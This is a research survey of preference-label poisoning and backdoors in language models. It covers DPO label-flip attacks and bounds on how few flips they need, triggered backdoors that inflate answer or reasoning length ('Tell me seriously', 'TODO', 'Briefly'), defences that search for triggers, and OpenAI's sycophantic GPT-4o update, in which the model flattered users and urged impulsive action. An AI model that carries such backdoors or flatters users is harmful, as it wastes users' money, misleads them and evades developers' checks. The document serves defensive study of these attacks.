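At $z = 2$, the correct label pulls with a strength of 0.12, and the flipped label pulls in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.88. At $z = 0$, both pull with a strength of 0.5. A false label pulls harder on a clear case than on a close one, but the correct label it replaces pulls less by the same amount, so the total change is 1 in both cases.

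The difference in power between flips therefore comes from $v$. The length of $v$ determines how far the flip moves the gradient, and its direction determines which features gain. A developer can calculate $\beta\lVert v\rVert$ for every pair before training, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* bases a defence on this calculation.

Each flipped label changes the gradient, and these changes add up. An attacker who wants the chatbot to end up with particular weights calculates the gradient $g^\dagger$ of the clean loss at those weights, then looks for flips whose changes sum to $-g^\dagger$. If every answer's feature vector has length at most 1, a single flip changes the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert / (2\beta)$ flips.

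The attacker may need many more flips if they point in different directions. A hundred equally strong flips have 100 times the effect of one if they all point in the same direction, but only 10 times if they are at right angles to each other. The paper uses this to derive conditions under which no set of $K$ flips can reach a given target. These conditions are hard to use in practice because a developer would have to guess the target. Length attacks are also a bad case for the developer because the attacker chooses flips that all push towards longer answers.

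### Many sets of flips, one reward model

Kusaka and colleagues study a reward model that turns each answer into $n$ fixed features and scores it with a weighted sum of them. Training changes only the weights. For each feature, the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer can be added up over all pairs. These $n$ totals determine the trained reward model, provided that training finds the best weights and the pairs vary enough to determine them. Under these conditions, an attacker can replace one set of label flips with a smaller set that changes the totals by the same amount, and the researchers study how small that set can be.

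The invented example below has two features, length and formality. For each feature, each flip adds the rejected answer's value minus the chosen answer's value to that feature's total.

| Labels flipped | Change in the length total, in hundreds of tokens | Change in the formality total |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairs, each +1 in length and 0 in formality | +6 | 0 |
| Two pairs, one (+3, +1) and one (+3, −1) | +6 | 0 |
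| One pair (+6, +4) | +6 | +4 |

The first two attacks produce the same reward model, although one needs three times as many flips. The single flip in the last row changes length by the same amount but also rewards formality. It would be enough if length were the reward model's only feature. Kusaka and colleagues prove more generally that, with fixed features, adding features never reduces the number of labels an attacker has to flip and can increase it.

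To find the cheapest attack, let $q_i$ be 1 if the honest label in pair $i$ favours the first answer and 0 if it favours the second. Let $\Delta$ list the label changes in some known attack, and let $\Phi$ be a table with one column of feature differences for each pair. The attacker looks for changes $\zeta$ that solve

$$\min_\zeta \sum_i |\zeta_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi\Delta, \quad 0 \le q_i + \zeta_i \le 1$$

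The equation keeps all $n$ totals the same as in the known attack. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the overall minimum, and standard software can solve it. An attacker can adjust $N$ labels, one for each pair, and has to match only $n$ totals, so there are usually many solutions when $N$ is much larger than $n$. The best solution may change a label by a fraction, which is possible only if several people label the same pair. Otherwise the attacker has to round to whole flips, and the reward model no longer matches exactly.

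A developer would like to know the smallest number of flips that could produce a harmful reward. Kusaka and colleagues give a lower bound on it. Let $P = \Phi^\dagger\Phi$, where $\Phi^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Phi$. Multiplying $\Delta$ by $P$ removes the part of the attack that has no effect on the totals. No attack that produces the same reward model can then cost less than

$$\frac{\sum_i (P\Delta)_i^2}{\max_i |(P\Delta)_i|}$$

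Suppose an untrusted annotator labels $k$ pairs. If the bound for a target reward model is above $k$, the annotator cannot produce that model. If the bound is below $k$, the annotator may still be unable to produce it, but the developer has to treat it as possible.

The upper bound comes from constructing a set of label changes that is certain to work, so the smallest successful attack needs no more changes than that set contains. When each pair has only one label, this bound is generally no lower than the number of flips in the original attack. In simulations, the actual minimum lay between the lower bound and a rough estimate three to four times that bound.

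### How much the attacker saves

Kusaka and colleagues first tested the method on random features, starting from attacks that flipped about 10% of the labels. The method began to reduce the number of flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features. The reduction grew in proportion to the size of the dataset when the original attack flipped labels at random, but more slowly when the original attack was RankPoison.

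They then reduced the number of flips in the RankPoison attacks on Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 2. DPO changed the whole model in these runs, so they used the features from before training as an approximation.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Labels flipped after the reduction (5% before) | Increase in answer length, before and after the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 4.3% | 44%, 40% |
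| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 18 | 4.5% | 29%, 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 14 | 4.6% | 25%, 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 3.5% | 55%, 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 39 | 3.5% | 108%, 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 31 | 4.0% | 163%, 127% |

The method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 30%, with larger reductions on the larger dataset, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, with 3,820 pairs, the models had more features than training pairs, and the method did not reduce the number of flips.

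On PKU-SafeRLHF, the smaller attacks worked about as well as the originals. On HH-RLHF, the increase in Phi-3.5-mini's response length was half as large when the attacker flipped 30% fewer labels. The increase also shrank for the two Llama models, but by an amount within the margin of error.

All the reduced attacks still flipped at least 3.5% of the labels, and RankPoison had worked at 3% in its original experiments. Kusaka and colleagues did not test ordinary RankPoison with equally few flips, so it is unclear how much of the remaining effect is due to their method.

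The method also gives every flip equal weight. It can therefore replace several plausible-looking flips with one that a reviewer would dispute at once, so an attack with fewer flips may be easier to notice. RankPoison chose its labels to avoid such obvious flips.

### Finding flips that reach a target

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the attacker can only flip a label or leave it unchanged. This makes the problem much harder, and no known method solves every case quickly. The paper proposes two approximate methods. One uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding short combinations of vectors. The other is a greedy method that repeatedly picks the pair whose vector is most closely aligned with what remains of the target and subtracts that vector.

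The main test used Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, with features from a frozen DistilBERT model. The researchers selected some pairs at random and added up the gradient shifts that flipping their labels would cause. The methods had to identify the selected pairs from that total alone.

In a direct comparison with 7 flips hidden among 50 pairs, both methods found all seven. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method took 0.00014 seconds. After retraining, the poisoned model's probabilities were about 0.224 away from the clean model's. In the other runs on this dataset, models trained on the recovered flips were only about 0.012 away from models trained on the hidden ones.

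With 10 flips hidden among 401 pairs, the greedy method made more mistakes when many pairs had similar vectors. But the resulting models hardly differed even when it chose the wrong pairs. The paper attributes this to the small training sets. The result also fits Kusaka and colleagues' point that different flips can produce nearly the same model.

These experiments show that an attacker can quickly find flips that reach a target, but they don't show that a few flips are enough to do harm. Seven flips in 50 pairs is 14%, and the researchers chose targets they knew were reachable. The targets didn't represent a behavior such as "longer answers", and the model compared fixed answers instead of writing its own.

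### Selected pairs and random pairs

The best evidence that selection matters in full-size language models comes from an older paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* In it, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested attacks meant to make chatbots give harmful answers when a trigger appeared at the end of the prompt. They used DPO to train Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 42,537 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic.

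To select pairs, they first trained a chatbot on the clean data and calculated $z$ for each pair, which measures how strongly the chatbot had learned to favour the chosen answer. They then added the trigger to the pairs with the highest $z$ and flipped their labels. RankPoison's filter instead keeps pairs whose two answers are nearly tied.

The table gives results for Llama 2 after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated harm from 1 to 5. The other measure is how much the trigger changed the score given by a clean reward model, where higher values mean more harm.

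| Share of all pairs poisoned | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, selected pairs | Reward measure, random pairs | Reward measure, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

By GPT-4's ratings, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212, did as much harm as poisoning 4% at random. The advantage of selecting pairs was somewhat smaller on the reward measure. It also took time to appear. After two passes, GPT-4's rating was only 2.09 for the selected 0.5%, compared with 1.99 for random pairs.

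The gradient result suggests why these pairs were so effective. A high $z$ means that $v$ is long and points in the direction clean training moved the model, so flipping the label pushes the model in the opposite direction. More elaborate selection did not help. When Pathmanathan and colleagues used gradients to narrow the highest-scoring 5% of pairs down to 0.5%, the attack on Mistral became weaker.

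A trigger reduced the number of label flips needed much more than selecting the labels did. Without a trigger, flipping a selected 25% of labels on Mistral had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, and Pathmanathan and colleagues consider even 25% impractical.

Pathmanathan and colleagues missed most of these flips when they removed the 10% of pairs with the highest loss in a poisoned Mistral model, even though a clean model assigns the flips the highest losses. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the flips. The poisoned model had probably learned the trigger so well that the false labels no longer produced high losses.

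### Length and quality as targets

Flipping the pairs that a clean chatbot has learned best is most useful to an attacker who wants to reverse what the data teach. It should therefore work for lowering helpfulness when the data reward helpfulness, although Pathmanathan and colleagues tested only harm. It is less suitable for making answers longer, because a pair can have a high $z$ for reasons unrelated to length. For that goal, the attacker would do better to look for pairs whose answers differ widely in length, as RankPoison does.

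A length attack is also easier to prepare, because length gaps are much the same for every model. Of the 0.5% of pairs with the highest $z$, only 22% were the same for Mistral and Gemma, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who selects pairs by $z$ may therefore choose the wrong ones if they don't know which model the developer will train.

### Models whose features change

In a neural network, training changes the features as well as the weights on them. The two sigmoid terms still sum to one, but the shift from a flip becomes

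$$\beta\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

which changes as $\theta$ changes. An attacker can still choose flips that make the gradient zero at the target, but training may settle somewhere else.

The developer's guarantee is also weaker if the features change during training. In the worst case that Kusaka and colleagues consider, the features adapt until they track only the reward the attacker wants. The attacker then has to match one total instead of thousands, which can take far fewer label flips. But training may never produce such features, and Kusaka and colleagues call this worst-case bound too conservative for practical use.

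*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), which analyses attackers who add new pairs, also leaves open whether its attacks are feasible beyond linear and log-linear models. The experiments with RankPoison and with selected pairs leave little doubt that flipped labels can poison deep models, but nobody can yet reliably calculate the minimum number of flips needed.

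### An annotator with part of the data

Kusaka and colleagues describe their attacker as an annotator, but they let this annotator see the whole dataset and change any label in it. The method could also work for an annotator who sees only a share of the data, because once he has planned an attack on his own pairs, he needs only those pairs to look for one that changes fewer labels. If the simulations' rule of five pairs per feature holds, he would need about 15,000 pairs of his own for Phi-3.5-mini and 20,000 for Llama-2-7B, so this attack too suits a vendor better than a single person.

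The attacker would also need the features of the model the developer plans to train. If the developer starts from an open model, the attacker can download it, but he would have to guess the features of a company's unreleased model. An attacker who labels only a thousand pairs would have too few labels to match thousands of totals, so he could not use this method to flip fewer labels.

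## Length backdoors planted through example answers

An attacker can also make a chatbot wordier by altering demonstrations, the example answers that a model imitates during supervised fine-tuning. These attacks do not alter preference pairs, so they are not preference poisoning, but they show how long a poisoned model's answers can become while their content stays sound. In one experiment, about two dozen altered examples were enough to make summaries roughly seven times as long.

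### Long summaries for people who asked for short ones

In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models (two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from Google's Gemma 3) to summarise documents. Each document had a brief summary, which answered the instruction "Tersely summarize the above text", and a long one, which answered "Verbosely summarize the above text".

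The attacker altered 2% of the examples with short summaries, putting a trigger, either "seriously" or "Tell me seriously", before the instruction and replacing the short summary with the long one. One of the datasets, Multi-LexSum, covers civil-rights lawsuits and has 1,129 usable training cases, so 2% is about 23 examples. Experts had already written short and long summaries of each case, so the attacker did not have to write any. The other dataset, CNN/DailyMail, contains news articles with short highlights, which a language model expanded into the long summaries.

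Li and colleagues measure the effect with an inflation rate. With $|M(x \oplus I)|$ for the number of tokens that model $M$ writes after document $x$ and instruction $I$, the rate for a test instruction $I'$ is

$$\mathrm{IR}(I') = 100\% \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[|M(x \oplus I')|\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[|M(x \oplus I_{\text{terse}})|\big]}$$

A rate of 100% means that answers to the test instruction are as long on average as answers to the plain terse instruction, and 700% means that they are seven times as long.

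| | Multi-LexSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Average document, in tokens | 1,108 | 877 |
| Average brief summary in the training data | 30 | 65 |
| Average long summary in the training data | 157 | 200 |
| Inflation rate with "seriously", across the four models | 618% to 681% | 164% to 213% |
| Inflation rate with "Tell me seriously" | 671% to 727% | 192% to 229% |

"Tell me seriously" changed answer length by less than 7% in models trained without poisoned data. The larger models were no more resistant to the backdoor than the smaller ones.

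The inflation rate compares a model only with itself, so it would not detect a model that had become wordier on every prompt. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the poisoned and clean models on the plain terse instruction. The poisoned models' summaries were 95% to 112% as long as the clean models'. On Multi-LexSum, where a brief summary has about 30 tokens, even the largest difference is about three tokens, which a developer would probably ignore.

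A Llama model rated the quality of each summary from 1 to 5 for relevance and consistency, with instructions to ignore length. Relevance meant covering the important points without padding, and consistency meant that the document supported every statement. For the smallest model on Multi-LexSum, "seriously" raised relevance from 3.63 to 3.88 and consistency from 4.26 to 4.36. With an honest request for a long summary, the same model scored 3.91 and 4.34. On every model and dataset, summaries produced with either trigger scored higher than the terse ones.

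The relevance result is unsurprising, because a one-sentence summary of a lawsuit has to leave out important points, which lowers its rating. The consistency result is more informative, because a model that invented details to reach the extra length should have lost marks. But neither rating measures whether the user got the brief summary they requested. If quality includes following instructions, the attack lowers it even when the summary is accurate and well written.

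### A trigger that honest users type

Few people would add "Tell me seriously" to a request for a summary, so Li and colleagues tried a second kind of trigger, an instruction that itself asks for brevity. They replaced 2% of the terse examples with ones that paired "Briefly summarize the above text" with the long summary. On Multi-LexSum, the two Qwen models answered this instruction with summaries 6.8 and 7.1 times as long as their terse ones.

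Words that never appeared in the poisoned examples, such as "succinctly", "compactly" and "shortly", also triggered the backdoor. A user can therefore trigger it by accident, and replacing "briefly" with a synonym may not help. A reviewer might not notice the poisoned examples, because a 157-token paragraph is a fairly brief summary of a document seven times as long.

The clean models also wrote noticeably longer summaries when the instruction used a synonym of "tersely", although the increase was much smaller. They had probably learned to connect brevity with "tersely" specifically, because their training used no other word for it. The word "briefly" appeared only in poisoned examples, so no honest example taught the model what it should mean. This makes the experiment easier for the attacker than real training would be. A general instruction dataset probably contains many prompts that ask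 for a brief answer and get one, which would work against the poison. Li and colleagues did not test how many honest examples it would take to cancel 23 poisoned ones.

### Searching for the trigger

Li and colleagues also built a defence for someone who has the finished model but not its training data. The defender needs a small set of clean documents with brief and long summaries. The defender searches for a phrase that makes the model write much more than it should, then trains the model to ignore that phrase.

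For a candidate phrase $z$, the defender runs the model on the clean documents and calculates $\Delta L(z)$, the average number of tokens by which its answers exceed the brief reference summaries. A search for the highest values mostly finds explicit requests for length, such as "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed". These words are not evidence of a backdoor, since ten such words made summaries from clean Multi-LexSum models 5.5 to 8.3 times as long as the terse ones.

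Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, had already met this problem in a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor that made it call negative reviews positive after the phrase "Tell me seriously." When they ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed the model towards "positive", words such as "Effective" and "adept" came first and "seriously" came 830th. A list of forbidden words would not have solved the problem, because "seriously" also pushed the poisoned model strongly towards "positive".

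Their solution is to look at how a phrase changes the model's internal state. For each document, the defender records the vector inside the model at the end of the terse prompt, and measures how that vector moves when the prompt contains the candidate phrase. He then measures how it moves when the prompt honestly asks for a long summary. If the two movements point in similar directions, the phrase probably works by asking for length. The penalty $C(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The search maximises

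$$J(z) = \Delta L(z) - \lambda\, C(z)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. On one poisoned CNN/DailyMail model, with $\lambda = 500$, "Expanded" added 240 tokens and had a similarity of 0.124, for a score of 178. "Seriously" added only 221 tokens, but its similarity was 0.073, so it scored 185. The penalty moved "Expanded" from 1st place to 100th and "seriously" from 150th to 7th. In the film-review model, "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd.

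The search starts with single tokens and keeps the ten best. It then adds one token at a time, tries every order, and stops when an extra token improves the score by less than 10%. The model counts as poisoned if the best phrase lengthens its answers by more than a set threshold. To choose the threshold, the defender makes ten copies of the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in five of them, and looks for settings that separate the two groups, so the defender doesn't need another model that is known to be clean.

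| | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models flagged, out of every ten | 8 to 10 | 10 |
| Clean models flagged, out of every ten | 0 to 3 | 7 to 10 |
| Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered, out of 30 | 24 to 30 | 7 to 19 |
| Tokens of "Briefly" recovered, out of 20 | 14 to 19 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the search flags almost everything. With it, the search still flagged 13 of the 80 clean models, or 16%. This is a high rate if backdoors are rare. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, then out of 1,000 models the search would flag nearly all of the 10 poisoned ones and about 160 clean ones, so only about one in 17 flagged models would be poisoned.

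Some of the lengths in the search are also hard to reconcile with the main results. On the CNN/DailyMail model above, "seriously" added 221 tokens to brief summaries, which average 65 tokens, but the full trigger made that model's summaries only 2.3 times as long as its terse ones, which suggests an increase of about 85 tokens. More than 2,700 single tokens each added over 200 tokens, though most of them are presumably unrelated to the backdoor. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.

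To repair a flagged model, they put the recovered phrase into clean examples, kept the correct summaries as the answers, and retrained the model briefly. The real trigger then gave inflation rates of 100% to 114%, close to those of clean models. They reported the repair for "seriously" and "Tell me seriously" but not for "Briefly", and did not say what it does to a clean model after a false alarm.

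Running the search and preparing the ten copies would take about 30 to 87 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, depending on the model, or about a tenth of that on ten processors. A company about to deploy a model could afford this. But the defence works by looking for a trigger, so it cannot detect an attack that makes all answers longer, as the version of RankPoison without a trigger does.

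### Longer reasoning before the same answer

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Many products hide most of this text, so users may not notice when it gets longer. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that lengthens the reasoning by an amount the attacker can adjust. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a poisoned model, waits for a company to deploy it, and then sends it questions containing the trigger to tie up the company's computers.

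The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the word "TODO" to a question once or twice. Yi and colleagues took correct reasoning and had another language model add one redundant step for each "TODO", beginning with a phrase such as "Let's double-check". They then fine-tuned five reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 200 triggered examples and 100 clean ones, so the poisoned examples were few but made up two-thirds of the training set. In a further test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 20 examples for each setting of the trigger reasoned at greater length with two "TODO"s than with one.

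On two sets of mathematics problems and one of general reasoning questions, a single "TODO" made the output 2.2 to 4.4 times as long as that of a model trained on clean examples. Two made it 2.9 to 5.8 times as long. Models trained with one, two and three "TODO"s wrote still more when they received four, so they had learned a rule that extended beyond the counts in their training examples.

Accuracy rose in most cases and never fell by more than 3 percentage points. The table shows some of the results for questions with two "TODO"s. MATH-500 contains harder problems than GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

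| Model and test | Average output in tokens, clean and poisoned | Correct answers, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH-500 | 266, 859 | 28%, 64% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 273, 891 | 50%, 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, GSM8K | 130, 458 | 61%, 80% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 145, 424 | 88%, 88% |

Only the last row is a clear case of length inflation. In the others, the user pays for more text but gets more correct answers. The clean examples contained fairly short reasoning, which probably taught the models to stop too early on hard problems, and the extra checking partly made up for it. An attacker who wanted only to waste the user's money would have to choose questions the model can already answer.

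The backdoor survived two simple defences on GSM8K. When a system prompt asked for the most concise answer possible, one "TODO" still roughly doubled the output's length. Retraining on 100 new clean examples did not remove the effect either. Those examples did not contain the trigger, so they did not train the model to behave differently when it appears. Li and colleagues had more success because they recovered the trigger and then retrained the model on examples that contained it.

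*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) produced much larger increases with 500 training examples, 150 of them poisoned. The trigger was "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations." No ordinary user would type this, but Liu and colleagues suggest that a plug-in or prompt template could insert it.

In BadThink, the extra text is padding by design. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote several versions of a long passage that sounds like mathematical reasoning but contains no actual steps. It then scored the versions for fluency and similarity to real reasoning, and wrote new ones based on the best. The attacker put the final passage in front of the correct reasoning in every poisoned example. The passage had to reach a minimum length of 20,000 or 40,000 characters. (The main text gives these limits in words, but the appendix sets them in characters, which fits better with the 16,384-token limit on training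 examples.)

Across six models, the trigger made the reasoning 7 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 30 to 64 times as long on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues estimate that a response from the 32-billion-parameter model grew from about 300 tokens to 10,000, and that the response time rose from 5–10 seconds to 3–5 minutes. Anyone who watched response times would notice the delay. A classifier that looked only at style, such as sentence length and punctuation, could tell the padded reasoning from normal reasoning 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

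Liu and colleagues say that the final answers stay correct, but their results support this only for the larger models. The trigger changed accuracy by less than 8 percentage points in models with 14 or 32 billion parameters, but by as much as 86 points in smaller ones. Under their formula, the sign of the 86-point change means that accuracy rose. For that to be true, the clean model must have failed nearly all the grade-school problems, so the sign may be reversed. They tested only 15 questions from each set, so one answer changes accuracy by almost 7 points, and they removed some outliers before calculating the results. The increases in length are large enough to be convincing even with so few questions, but the claim about accuracy needs a larger test.

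### What examples and preferences teach about length

A model learns how long to write directly from example answers. Each answer ends with a special token that marks the end of the text, and the model learns to predict that token just as it learns to predict words. Training on a 157-token summary after "Tell me seriously" therefore teaches the model both what to write and when to stop.

*Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, much less subtle attack that shows this most clearly. The attack used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which accepts as few as ten examples. The training data contained nine ordinary examples and one that repeated the same text up to the model's limit of 16,384 tokens. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote 489 tokens on average when asked to repeat something many times. Afterwards it always reached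 the limit. The attack cost less than a dollar and hardly changed the length or quality of answers to ordinary questions. But because the prompt has to ask openly for repetition and the output is useless, the attack is a way to block a service, not to inflate its bills unnoticed.

When Gao, Pang and colleagues shortened the poisoned example, the repeated output also became shorter. They conclude that the longest answer in the fine-tuning data limits how much a model writes. Their evidence comes mainly from repetition, since the poisoned example did not lengthen articles or computer code. The other attacks fit this pattern loosely. In Li and colleagues' data, the long summaries were about five times as long as the brief ones on Multi-LexSum and three times as long on CNN/DailyMail, and the trigger had a larger effect on Multi-LexSum. In BadThink, tripling the minimum length of a shorter padding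 passage raised the growth on GSM8K from 3.8 times to 14 times.

A preference label sets no such target, which may be one reason why RankPoison lengthened the average answer by only about a third.

The trigger is probably another reason. As in PoisonBench, almost nothing in Li and colleagues' training data counteracted the poison when the trigger was present, whereas many unaltered labels counteracted RankPoison. The two attacks also used different models and tasks, so the gap between a third and seven times can't be attributed solely to the difference between preferences and examples.

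Preference training can teach a model to change its output length suddenly when the data contain a clear trigger. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in reasoning models, describes an attack called Breaking of Thought, which shortens output by making a model skip its reasoning and answer at once. The model then answers faster and with less computation, but often less reliably. An attacker can plant the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning or DPO, but the survey does not compare the strength of the two methods.

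A direct comparison would be easy to design. A researcher could take the same lawsuits, put "Tell me seriously" before 2% of the terse instructions, and mark the long summary as chosen and the brief one as rejected. They could then train one model on these pairs and another on the long summaries as example answers, to see how much of the difference comes from the form of the data.

It would also help to know whether a length backdoor survives later training. Li and colleagues stopped after supervised fine-tuning, but commercial developers usually train on preferences afterwards. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference data suppressed a harmful behaviour planted through example answers, and preference data that penalise wordiness might likewise suppress long summaries. But if none of the prompts in those data contain the trigger, the backdoor might remain intact, as it did after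 clean retraining in BadReasoner. Preference data are more likely to contain an everyday trigger such as "Briefly", so ordinary training may be most likely to weaken the backdoor that honest users set off most easily.

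## User feedback and unintended loss of quality in deployed chatbots

In most of the poisoning experiments, researchers trained small models and ran a handful of tests on them. Companies test commercial chatbots much more thoroughly, and millions of people use them every day, so there are more chances to notice a bad preference signal. Even so, several accidents show that such a signal can reach a deployed chatbot.

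OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly explained some of these accidents. None of their accounts, the latest from April 2026, describes an attacker who altered preference data to make a commercial chatbot wordier or less helpful. That doesn't rule out such an attack, because a company might mistake deliberately flipped labels for honest errors, or find them and not disclose them.

### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

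In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and unintentionally made it sycophantic, with no attacker involved, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that the chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, including fresher data and changes to how the chatbot used its memory of past conversations, together weakened the main reward signal,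 which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

An invented example shows how a new signal can reverse a chatbot's behaviour while the main one stays the same. Suppose the total reward is

$$(1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{votes}}$$

The main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the votes score the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. If the votes have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the frank answer leads by $(1-w) - 3w = 1 - 4w$ points. It leads by 0.2 points when $w$ is 20% and trails by 0.2 when $w$ is 30%. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the formula for the best chatbot gives 88% frank answers in the first case and 12% in the second.

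The same arithmetic applies when an attacker poisons one of several signals. The other signals may suppress the attack's effect for months, until the developer changes how much each signal counts for an unrelated reason.

OpenAI had published a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It describes votes as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, whereas the longer account presents them as an additional reward signal in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used votes in some other way. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals or says how large an effect each change had, and OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment.

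Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but models did not have to pass a test for sycophancy before release. It trusted the positive results from users over the testers' impressions and released the update.

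OpenAI also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one of the measures in its A/B tests, so it judged the update partly by the standard it had just trained the model to meet. A developer who sets aside part of a poisoned dataset for testing has the same problem, because the model will score well for doing whatever the attacker wanted.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was live for around five days on a service with 500 million weekly users.

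This is probably the closest public case to a quality attack without a trigger, because a preference signal made answers worse and the model still passed its tests. But the change was obvious enough for OpenAI to withdraw it within a week, and a saboteur would want a much smaller one. Neither account mentions whether answers became longer.

### A rewarded habit that lasted for months

OpenAI's models picked up a subtler habit from a reward signal, and the company took months to find the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI noticed the increase at the time but did not find it especially alarming.

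The cause was a reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy answers used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other answers.

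OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Similarly, RankPoison's "How" backdoor also lengthened answers to questions that did not contain the trigger. OpenAI suspects that the habit of mentioning creatures also spread because it uses some of its models' own answers as example answers for later training.

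OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor did, and OpenAI found many of them in its example answers. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them.

Wordiness caused by flipped preference labels could persist in the same way. If a developer trains the next model on a wordy chatbot's answers, removing the flipped labels will not remove the wordiness. Extra length would also be harder to detect than goblins, because developers can't find it by searching for a particular word.

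### Votes from a hostile user

Hillel and colleagues tested whether one user could deliberately exploit this kind of feedback. The user sent the coin-flip prompt and upvoted the false answer. The coin flip makes the chatbot's answer vary. If it never gave the false answer, the attacker would have nothing to upvote, and if it always did, the upvotes would teach it little. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, so the prompt also works on a large commercial model.

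The researchers simulated the votes and trained only small open models, mainly Zephyr-7B. Their standard setting used 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the attacker. The training method, KTO, learns from votes on single answers, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to compare.

| What the attacker promoted | Multiple-choice questions, before and after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|
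| A made-up animal called a wag | 5%, 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 34%, 81% | No clear effect |
| Computer code that skips a security check | not given, 53% | 60% |

Each figure is the share of answers that contained or selected what the attacker wanted. The false claims mostly appeared when the model chose between two statements. When it answered in its own words, it reverted to its earlier answers, even with up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false claims appeared in 16% of open answers. Insecure code was much easier to promote, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often.

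DPO gave much weaker results, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, although Hillel and colleagues describe the results as comparable to KTO's.

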